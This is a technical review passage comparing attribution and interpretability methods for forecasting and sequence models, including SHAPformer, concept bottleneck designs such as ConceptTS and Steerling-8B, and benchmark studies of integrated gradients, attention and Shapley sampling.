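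SHAPformer explains a load forecast about 800 times as fast as PermutationSHAP, but most of that speedup comes from grouping inputs. WindowSHAP, which groups inputs but has no masked training, is 137 times as fast as PermutationSHAP, and SHAPformer is about six times as fast as WindowSHAP. SHAPformer saves enough time to make up for its extra 3.2 hours of training after about 24 explanations compared with PermutationSHAP, or about 3,900 compared with WindowSHAP. For an operator who explains one forecast a day, speed is therefore a weaker argument for SHAPformer than the fact that its masked training makes removing an input a valid test.

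### A test with known importance

To check the attributions, Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 artificial load series. Each combines a daily pattern with weaker weekends and holidays, a small seasonal effect and a variable that scales the load up or down. Two more variables are pure noise. They computed the true importance of each variable as its Shapley value in the program that generated the data. Whenever they hid a variable, they redrew it 1,000 times in ways consistent with the visible ones and averaged the results.

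The importance error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between a variable's estimated and true share of total importance. The local error compares the values for individual forecasts.

| Attribution | Importance error | Local error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| Transformer, WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| Transformer, PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, selection weights | 8.04 | – |
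| Transformer, KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 |

SHAPformer's attributions were close to the true ones for every variable except the month, whose effect they understated. The month changes the load by at most 0.1, and the series contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the effect was probably hard to learn.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer has two sets of selection weights, one for past inputs and one for future inputs. Neither set resembled the true importance, and neither did any weighted sum of the two. The weights were also above zero for the noise variables, even though the model probably didn't rely much on noise, since it forecast this data as accurately as the ordinary transformer. This is the most direct evidence so far that its selection weights are a poor measure of importance. However, the test is based on Shapley values, which can be negative, and this puts weights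 without signs at a disadvantage.

The comparison with the other Shapley methods is less clear-cut. Those methods explain an ordinary transformer, which may use the variables differently from SHAPformer. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that the ground truth in their test describes the data, not any particular model. The test also defines removing a variable as averaging over its plausible values, which masked training teaches SHAPformer to do.

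*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows how much such a match can matter. It computed Shapley values for images of handwritten digits in two ways, by replacing missing pixels with zeros and by using a second model trained to handle missing pixels. It then ran deletion tests with both kinds of removal, where higher scores are better.

| Removal used for the attribution | Score when the test inserts zeros | Score when the test uses the second model |
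|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 |
| Second model | 4.44 | 3.15 |

Each attribution method scored best on the test that removed pixels the same way the method did. SHAPformer's low error is therefore good evidence that it learned the right averages, but it doesn't show that sampling methods describe the ordinary transformer inaccurately.

On the real load data, SHAPformer's attributions ranked past load highest, while WindowSHAP and PermutationSHAP on the ordinary transformer put more weight on the hour and the day of the week. Masked training may have led the model to rely on different inputs, or the methods may differ in how they define removing an input. Running WindowSHAP on SHAPformer would help separate these explanations.

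SHAPformer's importance shares also varied when Hertel and colleagues retrained it, by 1.60 percentage points on average. This was much less than for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (5.57), but more than for the sampling methods applied to the ordinary transformer (0.40 to 0.75).

### What groups hide

SHAPformer can show that yesterday's load mattered, but not which hour. Opposite effects within a day can also cancel out. The temperature group covers all 336 hours of both weeks, so its value can't separate last Monday's cold from next Monday's. The removals are valid only for whole groups, because hiding a single hour of load would again give the model a kind of input it never trained on.

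Smaller groups quickly make explanations too slow to compute, because each extra group doubles the number of subsets. Adding a second week of daily load groups would raise the time per explanation from 0.6 seconds to about 77 seconds, even if each run took no longer. Splitting just one day into hours would make 36 groups and raise the time to about 58 days. Hertel and colleagues suggest running only some of the subsets, so that the time grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the values would no longer be exact.

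Another approach, used in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), trains the network to output each input's value directly and adds these values to make the prediction. Training hides random inputs and penalises the gap between the prediction from the visible inputs and the sum of their values. In the example with A and B, the values have to add up to 10 but should also match the separate outputs of 4 and 2. The Shapley values, 6 and 4, are the closest compromise, missing each output by 2.

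The paper proves that the values are exact if training reaches the best possible solution, which real training may not do. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds a similar penalty to a transformer for tables. The model computes all the values in one run but fills hidden inputs with values from randomly chosen rows, so unlike SHAPformer, it can create unrealistic combinations of inputs.

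### What the values depend on

Even exact values depend on what the model does when an input is missing. In a forecast for late December 2019, SHAPformer's holiday flag raised the predicted load on ordinary weekdays. The model seems to treat low load as normal for that time of year, so a flag showing that a day isn't a holiday raises the forecast. A method that represented a missing flag as 0 would have given it a value of zero on those days, because the flag was already 0.

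The dependence is clearest when every input is hidden. For Chronos-2, which accepts missing inputs without special training, Hertel and colleagues had to choose the prediction for this case themselves, and they used the average load of the previous 48 weeks. With seven groups of inputs, that prediction has a weight of one seventh in each group's Shapley value. Choosing a figure 700 MW higher would therefore lower every group's value by 100 MW without changing the model or the forecast.

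SHAPformer learns this prediction instead. But independent 50% masks hide everything in only one of every 8,192 training examples, while the resulting output counts for a seventh of each variable's value. Errors in these rare cases could therefore affect every attribution. Training on more examples with nearly everything hidden, as the recipe for RoBERTa does, might reduce this risk.

Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data, because it learns to predict from any of several correlated inputs and shares the credit among them. Whether that counts as faithful depends on whether an explanation should show which inputs the model can use or which it used for a particular forecast. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and the model uses only the first when both are visible but switches to the second when the first is hidden. Removing either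 one alone doesn't change the forecast. If the temperature adds 10 MW to the forecast, each thermometer gets a Shapley value of 5 MW. This correctly reflects that the model can use either thermometer, but it didn't use the second for the actual forecast.

The Shapley value is therefore unnecessary for finding the effect of a single removal. SHAPformer can run once with the complete input and once without yesterday's load, and the difference between the two forecasts is the effect of removing that load. The 8,192 runs behind an explanation already contain the effect of removing any combination of groups, including all the interactions that the 13 published values average out.

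## Can predictions be routed through concepts that people can name?

Predictions can pass through named concepts, but the most accurate models also use information that bypasses those concepts, and a concept's score often carries more information than its name describes. When a model uses concepts, it attributes a prediction to a pattern such as "cold morning" instead of scoring each hour of temperature, which makes the attribution easier to understand but harder to trace back to the input.

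### From time steps to patterns

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for images. One network, φ, scores a list of concepts, and a second function, ψ, predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

input x → concept scores c = φ(x) → prediction y = ψ(c)

Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as the right answer. One loss trains the scores to match the concept labels, and another trains the prediction to match the right answer.

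Suppose a load forecaster has three concepts and a linear ψ:

forecast = 8.0 + 1.0·(cold morning) − 2.5·(holiday) + 0.5·(load rising)

With scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.6, the forecast is 9.2 GW, and the concepts contribute 0.9, 0 and 0.3 GW. These contributions satisfy completeness. They also satisfy agreement for any change to the concept scores, so a user knows without running the model that raising "holiday" from 0 to 1 lowers the forecast by 2.5 GW.

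The nonlinear part of the model is now in φ, which the attribution doesn't cover. "Cold morning" might depend on the temperature at 06:00, on a three-hour average or even on the load, and its contribution would be 0.9 GW in each case. Finding out which hour mattered takes another attribution, from the inputs to the concept score, which has all the difficulties described in the earlier sections. Removing one hour of temperature can also change several concept scores at once.

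The names can mislead too. If both losses train φ together, "cold morning" might score 0.90 on cold Mondays and 0.95 on cold Saturdays, which would let ψ distinguish the two days. This is called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable's contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing it, so a test that only changes concept scores can't detect the leak.

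One remedy is to add a side channel, an unnamed route for information the concepts can't express. This makes the model less likely to encode that information in the concept scores, but its predictions can then depend mostly on the side channel.

### Concepts inside a forecasting transformer

Autoformer is a forecasting transformer that separates trends from seasonal movements and compares stretches of the series instead of single steps. In *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) divided the second of the model's three encoder layers into three components and trained two of them to resemble chosen concepts. One concept is the forecast of a simple autoregressive model (a weighted sum of past values), and the other is the hour of the day. The third component isn't tied to a concept, so it acts as a side channel.

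They measured resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which works out how similar each pair of examples is within one representation, does the same within the other, and compares the two patterns. It is 1 if the representations are identical apart from rotation and scaling, and 0 if they are unrelated. The training loss is

L = (1 − α)·(squared forecast error) + α·(1 − average CKA)

with α = 0.3. They also removed the residual connection around the components, which would have let information skip them. The bottleneck still covers only the seasonal part of the series, because Autoformer handles the trend in its decoder.

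They tried the components both as attention heads and as slices of the feed-forward block's output. The table gives squared errors on six datasets.

| Dataset | Concepts in attention | Concepts in feed-forward block | No concepts | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.497 |
| Road traffic | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
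| Flu-like illness | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Transformer temperature | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

Two apparent gains from the concepts are doubtful. The 0.393 for traffic is probably a copying error, because the figure and its standard deviation match the absolute error in the neighbouring column of the original results, and the same design without a free component scored 0.627. On electricity, the results of the version without concepts varied widely between training runs, and a similar model reached 0.202. On the other datasets, the feed-forward version's errors were only 1% to 12% higher than those of the model without concepts. The autoregressive model, which anyone can read directly, had by far the lowest error on four datasets, so there was little reason to use a transformer on those four.

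On the electricity data, the feed-forward components had a CKA similarity of 0.61 with the autoregressive forecast and 0.77 with the hour of the day. The attention version scored 0.58 and 0.99. A component with a similarity of 0.6 may contain a lot of information that its label doesn't cover, and CKA doesn't measure how much the component contributes to any particular forecast.

To test the hour-of-day component more directly, van Sprang and colleagues shifted the timestamps by up to 23 hours, which misled the model about the time of day. They then replaced only that component's activity with what it would have been under the correct timestamps. In the feed-forward version, this brought the error almost back to its original level for every shift. In the attention version, it increased the error for small shifts, even though the component resembled the hour of the day almost perfectly. A component's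 resemblance to a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether it controls how the model uses that concept. The intervention also has limited practical benefit, because anyone who knows the size of the shift could correct the timestamps themselves.

### Letting a language model write the concepts

Hour of day is an easy concept because the data already contain it. For most others, someone has to label every example. Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, gave this job to a language model. Their forecaster is a convolutional network, not a transformer, and works like this:

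1. A program summarises each stretch of the training data by its averages, slopes and correlations, and groups similar stretches.
2. A language model reads these statistics once and proposes concepts, each with a name, a description and a line of code that tests for it. The test for "is this block cold?" checks whether the average temperature is below a threshold.
3. The tests label all the training data.
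4. The forecaster estimates the probability p of each concept for the look-back window, for each of 24 four-hour blocks of the forecast, and for the forecast period as a whole.
5. A decoder turns the results into a forecast.

Each concept reaches the decoder as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent":

c = p·e⁺ + (1 − p)·e⁻

The vectors are the same for every input, so only the probabilities p can carry information about a particular case, which limits leakage. But the decoder is nonlinear, so the forecast doesn't split into one contribution per concept. To see a concept's effect, a user has to change its probability and run the decoder again.

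Jiang and colleagues tested ConceptTS on fine-particle pollution in Beijing, using 96 hours of data to forecast the next 96. At the main site, its average error was 12.71 µg/m³, close to the 12.34 of XGBoost, the best competitor. But in this test, all models also received the actual weather and the levels of five other pollutants for the hours they were forecasting. Without that information, ConceptTS's error was 55.59 and the best competitor's was 54.78.

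The concepts for the past hardly mattered when the future inputs were available. Fixing them at their average values raised the error from 15.04 to 15.08, while fixing the concepts for the four-hour blocks in the same way raised it to 58.24. The main results therefore show little about whether concepts can explain how a model uses history.

The model easily learned concepts about levels, such as "cold" or "dry", and most had an AUROC above 0.9. Some concepts about trends scored below 0.7, probably because averages and slopes describe the shape of a curve poorly. On electricity load, the model did worse than every competitor, with an error of 0.350 on standardised data against 0.153 for the best. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the concepts, which describe conditions over a few hours and miss daily and yearly cycles.

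### Routes around the concepts

ConceptTS also has a side channel of four numbers, and training penalises its use. The table shows how the penalty affects the error with and without the side channel at test time.

| Weight of the penalty | Error of the full model | Error with concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The error of 12.71 that nearly matched XGBoost's comes from the first row, where the model relies heavily on its four unnamed numbers. With concepts only, it does worse than a random forest (26.73), though part of the increase in error may be because the decoder never trained without the side channel. The last row gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by using named explanations on this task. There the predictions depend almost entirely on the concepts, and the error is 25% above XGBoost's.

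With the side channel off, Jiang and colleagues replaced the predicted probabilities with the true labels, which raised the error from 15.37 to 23.33. They suggest that a probability also conveys degree, so that 0.7 might mean "slightly cold" and 0.99 "very cold". That would be a mild form of leakage, because the probability would carry more information than a yes-or-no answer about the named concept. The error may also have risen because the decoder had rarely seen inputs made up entirely of zeros and ones. Reversing all the labels raised the error to 99.66, but this was almost inevitable because the concepts were the decoder's only source of information about the input.

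They also found a hidden route in ProtoTS, an earlier forecaster that mixes typical curves, or prototypes, according to how well each one matches the input. In their tests, the 12 matching scores stayed close to 1/12 whatever the input was, so reading them would reveal almost nothing about the forecast. Most of the information passed through a separate multiplier, which the network computes and which has no readable meaning.

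### Patterns without names

*A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series* (Wang, Cheng and Suo, 2025) introduces EXCAP, a model that uses unnamed, continuous segments of the series as its units of explanation. EXCAP cuts the series wherever the attention weights of a separate, pretrained network change sharply. A convolutional encoder turns each segment into a vector, and a decoder predicts each output using only the variables that a fixed causal graph allows.

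The graph guarantees that a variable it excludes can't affect that output through the decoder. It also seems to contain useful information. On transformer temperature, the squared error was 0.248 with the graph, 0.270 without it and 0.298 with a random one. The segments come with no such guarantee, because another network's attention determines which ones count as important. EXCAP also feeds the encoder trends and frequencies from the whole series, so information can reach the prediction without belonging to any one segment.

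To test the attributions, Wang and colleagues replaced the top 15% of inputs with zeros. With EXCAP's attributions, AUROC on brain recordings of epileptic seizures fell by 0.38 from 0.99, while no other method lowered it by more than 0.04. On heart recordings it fell by 0.23, against 0.08 for the next best method. But on chip-manufacturing data, integrated gradients caused a larger fall than EXCAP (0.17 against 0.13), contrary to the paper's claim that EXCAP always did best. As in other deletion tests, part of the fall may come from the zeros themselves and from removing whole segments instead of scattered points.

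### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, is a language model with eight billion parameters that applies this idea. Guide Labs built the model, so it has an interest in showing that such models work well and cost little.

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. It learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is masked, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can attend to every token in its own block and in earlier blocks. The mask token appears throughout training, so it can serve as the absence baseline, and masking a word meets the condition of validity.

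In practice, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, with the mask's vector as the baseline, instead of removing tokens one at a time. They write that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the token, but training included only the two ends, never a vector halfway between "election" and the mask. Masking each token in turn would avoid this problem but require one run per token.

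The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final linear step that scores each possible token. It splits the transformer's output vector h into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is the learned vector of a named concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active the concept is. Uⱼ and uⱼ are the same for unnamed concepts, which the model finds for itself and which are three times as numerous. The residual ε is whatever is left. Since the final step is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

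score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

where W_y is the vector for token y. Here is an invented example for the word "ballot":

| Part | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "State elections", activity 0.8 × effect 2.5 | 2.0 |
| All other named concepts | 1.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 4.0 |
| Residual | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 |

Setting "state elections" to zero and holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.0. The table gives exact effects only for changes inside the concept layer. Masking the word "election" in the prompt makes the transformer compute a new h, which can change every row of the table. The layer also doesn't show which words made "state elections" active.

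The split is exact by definition, because ε is whatever the concepts leave out, so even random concept vectors would give an exact split. The split is informative only if training makes the model rely on the concepts, so Guide Labs randomly drops the residual during training and penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts. To limit leakage, where the named concepts carry other information, it also replaces the predicted concepts with the labels, always at first and about half the time later in pretraining. This reduces the opportunity for leakage but doesn't remove it.

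### Where the names come from

The concept library began with 6.6 million documents, which Guide Labs cut into 44 million short passages. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for them. Clustering, filtering and merging reduced these to 33,732 concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the training text with them. The labels apply to whole passages, so training only requires a concept to be active somewhere in the passage:

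P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's activity at token t. Two tokens with an activity of 0.5 give 0.75. The formula doesn't require the model to place the concept on the right word.

Guide Labs tested whether people recognise the concepts by showing nine people only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing who had written the names. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The library's names are therefore at least as good as human ones, though the sample covers only 0.1% of the library.

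That study concerns the labels, not what the model learned to do with them. Another check used a language model to compare each concept's name with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. The average match score was 3.77 out of 5. This suggests that most vectors have roughly the right meaning, but a vector can promote the right words and still carry other information.

### How much the concepts explain

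Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each prediction that passes through concepts as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

Steerling-8B averages 0.876, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. But the 87.6% includes unnamed concepts, so the share a person can read is smaller. In the "ballot" example, the measure is 0.875, although named concepts supply only 3.0 of the 8.0 points. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also be high when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If named concepts add 5, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 0.91 even though the net score equals the residual's contribution.

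Removing the residual would have automatically raised the measure to 1, but Guide Labs kept the residual because removing it weakened the model too much. As in ConceptTS, the unnamed route improves performance.

Controlling the text by changing concepts also worked less well than the exact formula might suggest. After pretraining, Guide Labs pushed the model towards 72 random concepts by adding their vectors in earlier layers, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. The concepts appeared more strongly than when the prompt asked for them (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never trained with added concept vectors, so this intervention failed the validity condition. They added such training in a later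 phase.

### Scale and cost

Guide Labs tested whether concepts hold back larger models by training autoregressive and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute. It concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale. Loss fell faster with compute in the models with concepts, partly because the layer makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This made the smallest concept models unusually inefficient, so the later improvement looks steeper.

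Extrapolating from small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but fairly close for such a large extrapolation.

All four interpretability measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. The table compares Steerling-8B with two predictions from the small diffusion models, one based on compute alone and one on model size and amount of data.

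| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share through concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between vector and name | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Madsen and colleagues note that overlap was lower than compute alone predicted but more than twice what size and data predicted. Results from the small models are good evidence that these measures improve with scale, but the predictions are too imprecise to show how far the improvement continues. None of the measures isolates the share of the model's output that named concepts explain, which matters most to someone reading the explanation.

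On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the average of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models were also trained on different data and Steerling-8B uses diffusion, which most language models don't.

Training a model to handle missing words can harm it if too much of the text is masked too often. During pretraining, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. In a short follow-up run, masking a uniformly random share of tokens raised the score from 0.298 to 0.416, while continuing with heavy masking lowered it to 0.280.

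### Small circuits instead of scores

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then remove the parts of the model the task doesn't need and examine the small circuit that remains. The circuit shows how the model carries out the task, whereas Steerling-8B's concept layer shows what contributed to one output and leaves the transformer beneath it opaque. However, a circuit doesn't give each input a score, and someone has to find and interpret one for each task. Making the weights sparser also makes a model of a given size less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off between interpretability and capability, but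 Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far below the size of Steerling-8B.

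## How do built-in attributions compare with those computed after training?

Built-in attributions don't consistently beat good post hoc methods. In studies that compare many methods, integrated gradients almost always do well and attention weights are inconsistent. TimeSliver, the only fully built-in design in a broad comparison, comes close to integrated gradients but doesn't beat them. Rankings also change with the model, the dataset and how the test removes inputs, and when a method wins a comparison, its designers have usually run that comparison.

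### The right time but the wrong variable

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the first large comparison on series with many variables. They filled grids of 50 variables by 50 time steps with random noise, then marked the class by adding or subtracting 1 in every cell of a chosen region. The region might be a box in the middle, a box that moved from one series to the next, a few time steps across most variables, or a few variables across most time steps. They combined ten designs with seven kinds of noise to make 70 datasets.

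They trained two recurrent networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, and report results for ten post hoc methods on models with more than 95% accuracy. To test an attribution, they replaced its top-ranked cells with new noise from the process that generated the series, so the altered series contained no impossible values. They also measured how well each attribution recovered the planted region.

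Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. In the load example, such a method would highlight the temperature and the holiday flag at 08:00 even though only the load at that hour mattered. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of method, and on the recurrent LSTM no method clearly beat random scores.

The problem seems to arise when an input has both a time axis and a variable axis. Attributions improved when an image network received this grid as a picture, and when Ismail and colleagues flattened it into a single long variable. They leave the mathematical reason open.

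Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution map for the full input.
2. Mask all variables at one time step, recompute the map and add up the absolute changes across it. The total is that step's time score. Repeat for every step.
3. For each step with a time score above a threshold, mask one variable at a time and add up the changes in the same way, which gives a variable score.
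4. Multiply the two scores.

If 08:00 has a time score of 10, and load and temperature have variable scores of 4 and 1, their final scores at 08:00 are 40 and 10. The table shows how well the scores recovered the planted cells for the convolutional network, as measured by a weighted version of AUPRC. DeepSHAP combines Shapley values with differences in activity between the input and several baselines.

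| Method | Box in the middle | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient, rescaled | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling helped, but the scores stayed far below 1. Rescaling also requires a lot of computation. A 50-by-50 grid needs 51 maps for the first two steps and up to 2,500 more for the third.

Rescaling has another weakness, which is that it measures changes in the attribution map, not changes in the output. The linear load forecaster from the first section has the same gradient for every input, so masking an hour wouldn't change its gradient map. Rescaled gradients would therefore score every cell zero, including the loads that determine the forecast.

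### Good rankings with the wrong sizes

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the classes in these synthetic tasks differ only by a constant shift, so a model can solve the tasks without learning anything about the order of events. They add that a model needn't use exactly the planted region.

Their own synthetic task has six signals of 500 steps. Two randomly chosen signals each contain a short wave, and the class depends on whether the waves' frequencies add up to at least 60. They also used FordA, a set of sensor readings from a car component, and heart recordings (ECGs) in which the model had to detect a fault in the heart's electrical conduction.

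To make removal a fair test, every model was trained with random blocks of noise covering up to 80% of the series, and the same kind of noise was used in the test. This resembles the masked training in the section on removing inputs. As noise replaces the top-ranked steps, the predicted probability falls. The score is the area under the curve of this relative fall, so higher is better. The table gives results for the transformer. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline and passes the differences back through the network.

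| Method | Synthetic | FordA | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.943 | 0.650 | 0.619 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.943 | 0.382 | 0.584 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.929 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.652 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.156 |

Across the transformer, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values but scored below random in four of the nine, so the difference must come from the quality of the estimate. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to a limited number of altered inputs, which is hard when the input has 3,000 cells.

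Turbé and colleagues also checked the sizes of the scores. Replacing steps that hold 30% of the positive attribution should cause 30% of the fall caused by replacing all the positively scored steps. None of the six methods met this standard. They note that a step with a score of 0.1 matters more than one with 0.05, but may not account for 10% of the prediction. Their check is close to a test of agreement on valid inputs. Some error was inevitable, because only an additive model can satisfy agreement exactly, but the result means people should read these scores as rankings.

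A good ranking can still be useful. On the heart recordings, Shapley value sampling highlighted a compact region that cardiologists also examine. It showed that the model relied almost entirely on one of the 12 recorded signals, while doctors also use others.

### Ten methods on viewing histories

Neither of these studies included a built-in attribution, but *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (September 2026), from researchers at the bank Capital One, compares nine post hoc methods with TimeSliver, described in the section on contributions that add up. On one of its two datasets, KuaiRand, a model predicts from a user's last 100 or 1,000 interactions whether the user will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. On the other, MovieLens, it predicts the next film from a history of 200.

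The test uses two models with the same architecture:

1. Train model A on complete histories and compute its attributions.
2. Train model B on histories in which each interaction has a 5% chance of being masked.
3. Sort each history by model A's scores and cut it into 20 groups of equal size.
4. Mask one group at a time in model B's input, and record model B's average probability for the target.
5. Calculate the correlation between the groups' average scores and these probabilities.

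Masking important interactions should lower the probability, so the best possible correlation between scores and probabilities is −1. For example, average scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with probabilities of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72 give −1. Probabilities of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 would also give −1, so the test can't show whether the effects are large enough to matter.

The table gives the main results. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers built for recommendation. Attention tracing is attention rollout, read from the last position in the history.

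| Model | Method | KuaiRand, 100 | KuaiRand, 1,000 | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| Convolutional network | Gradient SHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| Convolutional network | DeepLIFT | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| Convolutional network | KernelSHAP | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| Convolutional network | LIME | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
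| Convolutional network | GradCAM | +0.067 | +0.458 | +0.021 |
| Ordinary transformer | Attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Ordinary transformer | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
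| BERT4Rec | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| TimeSliver | Built-in scores | −0.961 | −0.888 | −0.841 |
| None | Random scores | −0.071 | +0.064 | −0.012 |

Attention tracing on the ordinary transformer ranks interactions by importance almost perfectly on MovieLens but almost in reverse on KuaiRand, where a score of +0.930 means that masking the interactions with the most attention lowered the probability least. This may be because attention favours recent interactions, which matter more for choosing the next film. Integrated gradients assign most importance to the latest interactions in MovieLens but spread it evenly over the history in KuaiRand.

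SASRec's poor results may instead arise because it attends only backwards in time. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout attributes too much to early positions in such models. Attention tracing worked better on BERT4Rec, which attends in both directions.

Weighting attention by its gradient improved the score in all nine combinations of transformer and dataset. This is the cleanest result in the benchmark, because both methods explain the same model. The comparison between integrated gradients and attention is weaker, because the benchmark applied integrated gradients only to the convolutional network, which may be easier to explain than the transformers.

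TimeSliver's scores have the same problem, since they describe a different model. They are worse than those of integrated gradients on all three tasks, but only the gap on MovieLens clearly exceeds the variation between runs. TimeSliver matched the convolutional network's accuracy on KuaiRand with about a seventh as many parameters. On MovieLens it was less accurate than every other model, with a ranking score of 0.367, while the others scored 0.411 to 0.431. Akash Pandey is the first author of both TimeSliver and this benchmark, which is a reason for caution, although TimeSliver doesn't rank first in the results.

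A more serious limitation is that the test removes inputs from model B while the attributions describe model A. If model A relies on one video and model B on another, a faithful attribution of model A will score badly. Computing attributions for model B and then masking its inputs would avoid this without extra training.

The benchmark also discards the signs of many scores. Gradient methods give one number for each entry of an interaction's vector, and the benchmark combines these into a length, which can't be negative. An interaction that strongly lowers the probability therefore gets a high score. Masking it raises the probability, so the test penalises the method for finding it.

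### What happens with a thousand interactions

Gradient-weighted attention on the ordinary transformer became less reliable as the history grew:

| Interactions | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.746 | −0.825 | −0.808 | −0.946 | −0.368 | −0.666 | −0.308 |

The benchmark attributes the decline to softmax, which tends to spread attention more evenly as the number of positions grows. This can't be the whole explanation. The decline is irregular, and gradient-weighted attention still scored −0.983 on SASRec and −0.923 on BERT4Rec with 1,000 interactions, although both models use softmax. (The benchmark's appendix lists these two models as trained only on MovieLens, which conflicts with their KuaiRand results, so this counterexample needs confirmation.)

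The benchmark also measured the stability of attributions, which is different from their faithfulness, by zeroing up to 25% of the interactions at random and comparing the attributions of the remaining ones before and after. No reliable method lost more than a quarter of its correlation. Integrated gradients were among the most stable, while TimeSliver was among the less stable on KuaiRand.

### Attention in hospital models

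Hospital records allow a better comparison of attention with integrated gradients, because researchers have applied both methods to the same models. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) were not promoting a new attribution method in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three models on records from a US hospital: the recurrent network StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. The models predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

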